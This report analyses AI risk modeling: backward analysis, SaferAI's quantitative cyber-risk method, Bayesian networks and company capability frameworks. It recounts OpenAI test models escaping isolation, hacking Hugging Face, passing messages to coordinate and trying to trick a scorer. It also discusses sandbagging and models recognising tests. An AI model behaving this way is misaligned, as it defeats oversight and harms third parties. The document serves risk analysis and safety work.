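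The deployment context is the task and the environment in which the system does it. An organization should decide whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It should also ask whether the task needs each affordance, such as an internet connection, and consider every action that affordance could make possible. Permissions are what the organization authorizes the system to do with its affordances, and they should be the minimum the task requires.

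The pension administrator could use this approach without any theory about the agent. Overnight maintenance of records tied to live payments is high-stakes. The agent needs access to the database but probably not to the internet, so the administrator can remove the connection. It needs permission to mark a record for deletion but not to delete it. These limits would make theft and permanent loss harder, whether the cause is a clerk, an attacker, the model or a bad label.

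Stix and colleagues expect such limits to remain necessary. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" without any misalignment, which could happen even if researchers solved alignment completely. That is a good reason not to rely on a safeguard that addresses only one cause, though their two triggers don't include malicious users or outside attackers.

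The main difficulty is that agents need access to be useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access, and they warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it. Considering every action an affordance makes possible is also difficult, because it requires thinking of uses the designers never intended.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

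OpenAI had this difficulty in July 2026, when it was testing whether several of its models could break into software. The models were isolated from the internet but could still use an internal service for installing software packages. They exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, so that agents meant to work separately could cooperate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model the company did not plan to release.

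News outlets described the cause differently. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) treated the hack as an accident, while Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the language of misalignment. For Hugging Face, the hack was a compromise, since outsiders had taken over some of its systems. These descriptions are compatible because each describes a different party.

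OpenAI says a main cause was that agents tried to cheat on the test by looking up solutions, which neither the company nor the test's designers intended. This is misalignment as this report defines it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) supports this account. Investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. But OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they did not trace how the behavior developed during training.

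Other conditions contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the test. One of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in July did not know how serious it was. Calling the cause "misalignment" is accurate but leaves out several things that OpenAI could have changed.

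Hugging Face had to act before it knew any of this. Five days before OpenAI said the models were its own, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes faster alerts for its security staff and advises users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. Both measures made sense whether a criminal, a government or a runaway test was behind the attack.

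OpenAI's response depended more on the cause. It is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Knowing only that someone had broken into a server would not have been enough to choose these changes. OpenAI also introduced measures that do not depend on the cause, including stronger isolation and monitoring. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

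An analyst who started from a model's ability to break into software would have listed attacks on other companies as a possible harm. But a developer usually chooses safeguards after seeing a test's result, and in this case the intrusion and its damage occurred during the capability test itself. The result would also have depended on the setup. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT.

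A backward analysis might have started from "one of our models damages another company's systems". The analyst would then ask which running models could reach the internet, with no reason to skip models under test. But OpenAI had already thought of escape, so it built and checked the isolation. The models got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Adding "the isolation fails" to a diagram would not have helped unless the analyst also asked who would notice, a question that leads to the missing monitoring. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, Shostack (2026) blames the incident partly on a failure to consider how to make boundaries work, a diagnosis that does not depend on what the models were pursuing.

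This analysis is much easier to construct now than it would have been in June, when missing monitoring on some internal tests would have been one gap among many. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But by that time in August, the company had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior.

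### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

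*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

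The account comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither CNN nor the later reports established what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, the cause was two mistakes. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the analyst apparently passed it on without checking the key facts.

Other causes could have produced the same report. An analyst who wanted a confrontation could have had the chatbot write it, a misaligned chatbot could have given the answer it expected the analyst to reward, or a foreign government could have planted a false manifest online. In each case, a false claim would have reached commanders in a format they trusted. The check that stopped the operation would probably have caught the false claim in the first two cases. It might not have caught the planted manifest, because the underlying intelligence would have been false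 too.

The incident is relevant to DeepMind's decision to set mistakes aside, although one near miss does not show that mistakes are as likely to cause severe harm as misuse or misalignment. Shah and colleagues rely on ordinary safety practices to keep severe harm from mistakes rare, including avoiding the use of AI where the stakes are extreme. The military was using AI in such a situation, and according to Schuler, it had no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

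A test for dangerous capabilities would have missed this pathway, since the harm came from the chatbot being wrong. An accuracy test could have measured how often the chatbot misreads manifests, but it would not have shown that an analyst would put the answer into an official format and that commanders would then send aircraft.

A backward analysis could have started from "US forces board a foreign ship on false grounds". For that to happen, commanders must believe a false report, and an analyst who asked what makes a false report believable could well have arrived at the standard format. But someone would have had to choose that outcome as the starting point. An AI developer might never have thought of it, and a military planner might have traced it to spies and faulty sensors without considering a chatbot.

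Some evidence suggests the case was hard to foresee. Adam Shostack, who teaches and writes about threat modeling, had published a short list of prompts for finding what can go wrong with systems built on language models. One is overreliance, or trusting a model's output without checking it. In *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) argues that this prompt could have led the military to add a simple check, such as asking which parts of a report came from AI. But he admits that when he wrote about overreliance in August, he had not imagined the Pentagon letting AI make decisions about missions without proper oversight.

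An expert had listed the general category, "overreliance," but not this specific case. The term covers almost any instance of someone believing a wrong answer, so it is easy to match to an incident afterward but much harder to turn into a warning about a particular analyst and ship. A fairer test would give analysts only what the military knew in January, when the Pentagon announced its plan to become an "AI-first" force, and see whether they listed this pathway and how many others they ranked above it.

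## Deciding which pathways matter

Any thorough backward analysis finds more pathways than anyone can test safeguards for, so analysts have to choose which to address first. STPA alone produces 320 questions for ten commands. A military planner who listed "a chatbot misreads a ship's manifest" in January would still have had to decide whether it deserved attention ahead of spies, faulty sensors and everything else on the list.

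Analysts shorten the list of pathways by grouping, pruning and ranking. A pension administrator might group those that end in a delete command, prune an unlikely one in which a foreign intelligence service bribes a cleaner, and test the rest in order of estimated risk. Grouping is fairly safe when one safeguard can block the whole group. Pruning is riskier, because people seldom look at a discarded pathway again until something goes wrong.

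### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the AI risk management organization SaferAI, describes a six-step method for making these choices with numbers. The steps are to choose representative scenarios, split each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, select evidence about what AI can do, estimate how much AI changes each part, and combine the results in a simulation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

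Each scenario combines an actor, a target sector and a vector, which is the type of attack. Actors range from hobbyists at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. With five actor levels, 16 sectors and seven vectors, there are 560 combinations.

According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, expert estimates for a single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Estimates for all 560 scenarios would cost $5.6 million, which a large AI company could afford, but one panel working through them in turn would need 86 years. Experts are also hard to recruit. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

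The team therefore favored attacks that have been common and removed combinations it considered unrealistic. It kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, and dropped near-duplicates. It also grouped targets with similar weaknesses, so each of the nine remaining scenarios represents a wider class of attacks.

This method works backward only in part. The team starts from attackers when choosing scenarios, but breaks down each attack by starting from the damaging event and working out what had to happen first, as in a fault tree. All nine scenarios are cases of misuse. The team measures harm only in dollars, although it acknowledges that cyberattacks can kill people.

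### Calculating expected harm

For each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

H = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of actors, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a successful attack. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The table works through a ransomware attack with invented figures.

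| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 2: gain administrator rights | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Step 3: spread to other machines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 4: encrypt the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $54 million |

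No factor rises by more than half, but the expected harm nearly triples. Without AI, attackers who reach step 2 are most likely to fail there, but with AI it becomes the step they are most likely to complete. SaferAI found a similar change in its model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Without AI, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. A company that chose its defenses from the older ranking could be relying on an obstacle that no longer stops attackers.

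### Estimating what AI adds

The team based its estimates without AI on incident data and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI, and had an expert review each model. To test whether a reviewer would catch errors, it sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch wrong numbers, but it does not test whether they would notice a missing scenario.

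The team then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from two capability tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers and then revised them. The small-company ransomware scenario has ten factors and five difficulty levels, which makes 50 estimates per expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five different cybersecurity experts.

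Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The output is a range of possible yearly losses.

### What the nine models found

| Actor level | Scenario | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
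| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage by a leading state | Lower |

Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a future AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, and this estimate was higher still. None of the four main factors consistently drove the increase. In some scenarios AI mostly made attacks more numerous, and in others it made them more successful or more damaging.

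The finding that risk rose in seven of nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team had already removed scenarios in which it expected AI to make no difference. The two decreases are also hard to interpret. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average by cutting off the most extreme values.

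A company that pruned its list by these figures would drop AI-assisted espionage. Yet Anthropic had already reported a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). One campaign is not enough to establish whether AI raises the average loss from espionage, but it shows that attackers were using the pathway.

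Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the results can help rank risks. The espionage result is a reason to doubt the rankings too. Another reason is that in the one scenario human experts also estimated, ransomware against a small company, they predicted far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

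A reader of SaferAI's post objected more broadly that a model could be badly wrong, however carefully experts estimate its parts, if it leaves out how attackers and defenders change their behavior. For example, attacks might increase sharply once they became profitable, and defenders might spend much more once losses mounted. The reader would rather ask experts to estimate the total risk directly. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. The team has not yet compared the two approaches.

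### When the factors rise together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, criminals make 1,000 attempts and 2 percent succeed. In the other, AI makes attacks easier, so criminals make 5,000 attempts and 10 percent succeed. The averages are 3,000 attempts and 6 percent, which multiply to 180 successful attacks. But the two futures contain 20 and 500 successful attacks, an average of 260.

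SaferAI's models capture some of this effect by linking factors to benchmark scores, but they don't account for more criminals joining in when success becomes more likely.

Jackson and colleagues propose representing such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each possible state, and arrows show which variables influence others. SaferAI also uses these networks, mainly to combine the factors within one scenario. Jackson and colleagues would break risks into variables that several scenarios share, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and track those variables together. An analyst then depends less on choosing the right scenarios at the start.

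A network also revises all its probabilities when new evidence arrives. Take the hospital whose approver misses half of the harmful requests from a compromised agent and a tenth of the others. Compromise accounts for 0.05 of the 0.08 harmful requests expected each year, or 62.5 percent. If the hospital learns that one got through, the probability that the agent is compromised becomes

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.1) = 89 percent.

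The hospital should then check its backups at once, because the attacker may have reached those as well.

The difficulty is that n factors can have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise links, which is 10 for five factors and 45 for ten. An expert who had given 50 estimates for SaferAI's ransomware scenario would face another 45 questions about how its ten factors vary together. The tables behind a Bayesian network can grow even faster. If ten yes-or-no variables influence another variable, the analyst may need a probability for each of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

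An analyst can omit most of the arrows, but each omission assumes that one variable has no direct influence on another. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network, like a fault tree, has trouble representing an approver who grows careless as the workload rises.

### Guarantees against unacceptable events

For some outcomes, even a low estimated probability may be too high. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by a team led by SaferAI, compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It finds that all five combine guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks, and it proposes the same for AI.

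Engineers give this kind of guarantee by showing that a system meets a precise criterion in precisely defined scenarios. With the float switch on the storage tank, for example, they don't have to estimate how likely an attacker is to try to overfill the tank.

Developers cannot currently give such guarantees about the behavior of their most capable models. They build a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it fits its training data, rather than by assembling parts they understand, so they have no blueprint from which to prove that it will never request a harmful deletion. Testing helps, but a model may behave differently in situations the tests did not include. The SaferAI team therefore calls for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

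Equipment around the model is more promising. If a pension administrator keeps one backup on a disconnected disk, no command from the agent can alter it. The guarantee depends on somebody keeping the disk disconnected and making sure it holds a good copy. OpenAI's isolation of its test models also looked secure until the models found previously unknown flaws in it.

This approach works less well when the model contributes information. If the end state is an engineered pandemic, the harmful step may be an explanation that a user reads, and the developer cannot intervene after that. For some of the worst outcomes, then, developers have to rely on probabilities that they cannot estimate well.

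### What the expert workshop concluded

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Its authors include the lead authors behind both the SaferAI method and the Bayesian network proposal. They want developers to use more risk modeling, which gives their criticisms of their own methods some weight.

They concluded that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover a fraction of what could happen. They also found no objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is large enough. If the lower bound exceeds the company's limit, the risk is too high, but if it falls below the limit, the company has learned very little, since the missing scenarios could push the total risk over it.

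Validation is difficult because the catastrophes have not happened, so there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. The experts suggested checking parts of a model instead. A researcher could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with one task and compare the result with the model's estimate. The researcher could also vary each input and see whether the conclusions change. These checks can expose a bad estimate or an unstable model, but they are unlikely to reveal a pathway that nobody included.

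The data are weak too. Experts need both benchmarks and incident records to make informed estimates. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how often people will use it to cause harm, and incident records often omit AI's role. Workshop participants therefore doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate.

The group recommends using several imperfect models and looking for agreement among them. Two models might give different estimates of yearly losses but both show that better backups would help more than stricter vetting of staff. That agreement would be useful evidence, unless both models left out something, such as fires in the server room, that could make them wrong about the backups.

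### How pruning can undo the gain in coverage

Suppose 50 real pathways lead to the loss of the pension records. An analyst who starts from capabilities finds 25 of them, and one who works backward from the loss finds the same 25 and 15 more. Coverage by listing rises from 50 to 80 percent. The administrator can test safeguards for only ten pathways and chooses the ten that seem most likely. If all ten come from the original 25, coverage by safeguards is 20 percent whether or not the analyst found the other 15.

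The pathways that only a backward analysis finds are often unfamiliar, with few past incidents and no benchmark to measure them. An estimate based on past incidents and benchmarks will therefore tend to rank them near the bottom.

SaferAI's scenarios show the same bias, as the team acknowledges. Experts had suggested that AI might bring new kinds of attacker, such as an AI agent acting by itself. In December 2025, the team argued that favoring familiar attacks was reasonable because novel ones would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. One incident does not refute an estimate about the whole range of risks, but the scenarios did not cover this kind of attack because they included only human attackers.

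Judgments about realism can go out of date just as quickly. The SaferAI team ruled out pairings such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure as unrealistic. But Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to run a sophisticated extortion campaign against 17 organizations in a month. They conclude that an attacker's skill no longer reliably limits the complexity of the attack.

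The nine scenarios also leave out rare but very damaging events, such as an attack by a self-spreading program that destroys data, like the NotPetya worm. Halstead and Righetti (2025) modeled that threat separately in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A company that relied only on the nine scenarios would have no estimate for it.

The risks from discarded pathways also add up. If the administrator sets aside 30 pathways, each with an estimated probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, their combined probability is about 3 in 10,000 a year. If the probability of one of them is actually 1 in 1,000, the total is about 13 in 10,000, more than four times as high. An analyst who has discarded all 30 is unlikely to discover the error.

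Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has modeled, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other". Suppose an attacker can enter a network by two known routes, which work with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. Adding a leak of 0.1 raises it to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.23. SaferAI set the leak to zero for simplicity, which assumes that its list of routes is complete, although the team does not claim that it is. A nonzero leak would make the estimate better reflect unknown routes, but it would not identify which route to block.

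The workshop participants wanted analysts to track the assumptions behind each estimate and revisit them when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable model. An administrator could do the same for discarded pathways by recording the reason for dropping each one, such as "the agent has no internet access," and reconsidering the pathway if that changes.

The administrator could also reserve part of the budget to check the ranking. Eight of the ten tests might go to the highest-ranked pathways and two to pathways drawn at random from those discarded. If the random tests kept revealing serious weaknesses, the administrator would have good reason to distrust the ranking.

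## How capability-based frameworks decide what to test

Frontier AI companies also have more pathways than they can test, and most of them shorten the list at the start by picking a few risk domains, such as biological weapons. They work out which abilities a model would need before it could contribute to a catastrophe in each domain, then test for those abilities. This excludes pathways that need no unusual ability, such as the pension administrator's untested backups, before any ranking takes place.

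### From a risk domain to a deployment decision

The usual procedure has five steps, and OpenAI's rules on biological weapons are a typical example. OpenAI first names the domain. It then sets a capability threshold, called "High", which a model reaches if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. Next, it runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached the threshold. If so, it adds safeguards and tightens security. Finally, it decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model.

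A second threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. A model at this level needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes several kinds of evaluation that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, because a low score may reflect a clumsy prompt. In its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques such as prompting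 the model to reason step by step.

Nine of the 12 company frameworks that METR compared use capability thresholds. The exceptions are Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must also define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, are optional.

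### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that helps people with basic training make known weapons, and the other covers AI that could replace the rare experts able to design new ones. The third threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. The fourth covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. This threshold is unusual because the first two conditions describe how people use the system, so Anthropic labels the column of thresholds "capability or usage threshold".

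Anthropic used to attach firmer consequences to its thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

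OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach when the company published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

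| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Causes considered | Misuse, misalignment, compromise | Misuse, misalignment, compromise | Misuse, misalignment, compromise |
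| End states stated? | Partly: for new weapons, harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Yes, as a general level of harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Loosely: "severe harm" |
| Internal deployment covered? | Yes, for internal models that pose significantly more risk than those already reported on | Yes, including safeguards during development at the Critical level | Yes, for large-scale internal use at the machine-learning research levels |
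| What triggers action | Anthropic's judgment that a threshold has been or will be met | Test results and expert judgment | A model reaching a Critical Capability Level |

Compromise appears in all three columns mainly because the companies worry about model theft. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for mistakes, so the chatbot's developer could have complied with any of them even if the false report about the Chinese ship had started a war.

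The end states in these frameworks are also broader than the ones in a backward analysis. OpenAI's figures, much like those in California's law, specify how severe an outcome must be but not what the outcome is. An engineer who put "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" at the top of a fault tree would learn almost nothing about which equipment or people to examine.

### The threat models behind the thresholds

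Companies generally set capability thresholds by thinking about pathways to harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities the model would need. OpenAI writes a threat model for each area it tracks, and an internal safety group reviews it. Meta's framework begins with catastrophic outcomes, but it also ends up testing capabilities. These frameworks therefore differ from backward analysis in degree, mostly in how much of the pathway a company keeps once it has set the threshold.

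Keeping only the capability can be quite sensible. Suppose an analyst draws a fault tree for an engineered pandemic and every pathway in it includes event C, "the model can guide a novice through the laboratory work". Then

P(pandemic by a listed pathway) ≤ P(C).

If tests show that C is very unlikely, the developer can set aside all of those pathways without knowing how many terrorist groups are interested in viruses or which laboratories sell to strangers. In CCE terms, the capability is the trunk of the tree, and only the developer is well placed to examine it.

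The inequality has two weaknesses. It applies only to pathways that include C, so it doesn't cover an experienced virologist who needs help with shipping rather than laboratory work. It also becomes useless once the model has the capability, because P(C) is then 1, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway. After that, the risk depends on the rest of the tree, including who has access, what the filters catch and whether anyone monitors use. A developer that kept only the threshold would have to rebuild the analysis when it was most urgent.

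The choice of areas to track also limits what gets tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These conditions keep a small team from chasing every conceivable danger, but the "measurable" condition excludes any danger for which nobody has a good test, however serious it is. The "novel" condition probably excludes familiar accidents that AI merely makes more common, such as deleting the wrong database.

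### What capability tests do well

A capability test produces results that others can check. Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks and compare scores, whereas SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed widely about ransomware. A developer can also run the same test on successive models to see how fast an ability is growing.

A company can run these tests before anyone has deployed the model, which matters a great deal when it doesn't know who its customers will be. OpenAI can test what its models are able to do, even though it could not have drawn a control structure for every hospital and pension office that might use them.

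Capability-based frameworks can also be fast. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity by its upcoming model Astra. Based on those results and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The process worked as intended and took days, whereas a CCE engagement takes most of a year. OpenAI also acted because it could not rule the capability out, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

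Another argument for testing is that it can reveal abilities nobody had connected to an outcome, as it might reveal the risk of theft in the pension case. But this is an advantage of open-ended testing, and the frameworks mostly prescribe narrower tests. An evaluation of whether a model has reached a biological threshold is unlikely to reveal that it can manipulate accountants. To account for such abilities, a company has to let testers explore and then add what they find to its list of domains. OpenAI's five conditions allow additions, but somebody must first make a case that the new danger is plausible.

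### What the tests leave out

The model that a company tests is only one part of the system that people use. The pension agent, for example, can overwrite the backups because the pension office gave it permission to do so, on systems the developer has never seen.

A developer's own safeguards can be the weak point. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's document of that name, says that Anthropic then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The gap did not change what the model could do, so weekly capability tests during those eleven months would not have found it.

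Tests also become less informative as models improve. The same commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, with models now scoring at or near the top. Suppose last year's model solved 47 of a benchmark's 50 tasks and this year's solves 49. The difference could be luck, and the scores don't show whether the new model could do work ten times as hard. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers tried hard enough to draw it out, but a perfect score shows only that the model can do at least what the test requires. Once scores are high, a company needs some other argument to claim that its model is below a threshold.

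When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not reached its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it liked. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the same trend across public models and added that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

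Models may also recognize a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being checked will pass, and one that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, will look less capable than it is. More tests of the same kind don't help if the model can recognize all of them. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. For the most advanced systems, it asks developers to consider that an AI may have manipulated much of their key safety evidence.

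Capability tests are still useful. Saturation and sandbagging weaken the case that a model is safe, but a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test does have that ability. The tests are therefore better for identifying dangerous abilities than for ruling them out, and company frameworks have used them for both.

### Tests of whole systems, safety cases and risk reports

Defenders of capability-based frameworks can answer many of these objections by pointing out that the companies now test whole systems as well as bare models. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it plans to make its own testers better at this than those outsiders combined. These tests cover the model and its filters together. The setup makes a large difference, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face intrusion. But a developer can test only the systems it can reach, so OpenAI can test a model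 inside ChatGPT but would have to guess at the pension office's setup.

A more ambitious response is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024 because it thought predefined tests might miss emerging risks. It replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Its current policy describes what an argument should establish but does not specify which controls would establish it.

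For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue all of the following:

- no user, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model;
- even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, get no significant help in causing one;
- nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

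This is close to consequence-first reasoning. Each line has the same outcome but a different cause: misuse or compromise, then an insider, then misalignment. A team writing the argument would have to ask what could make each line false, and would soon be examining staff permissions and internal tools. The threshold in the left-hand column of Anthropic's table determines when the work starts, while its scope depends on the argument in the right-hand column. However, the right-hand column contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

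Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threat models, the evidence about capabilities and behavior, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It covers publicly deployed models and some internal ones, including at least any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also describe cases where its safeguards differed from what it had previously reported, the kind of requirement that makes an eleven-month gap public.

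OpenAI has also changed its framework. An online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but criticizes it for not specifying how much assurance a safeguard has to provide. Without a specified level, two people could disagree about whether the same safeguard was sufficient, and the company would decide.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's risk assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the way Anthropic had counted one missing answer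 as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later tests of the model. It also noted that Anthropic had looked for full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it.

METR has also run a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A company's own Risk Report still depends largely on what the company chooses to examine and disclose.

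### The December 2025 scores

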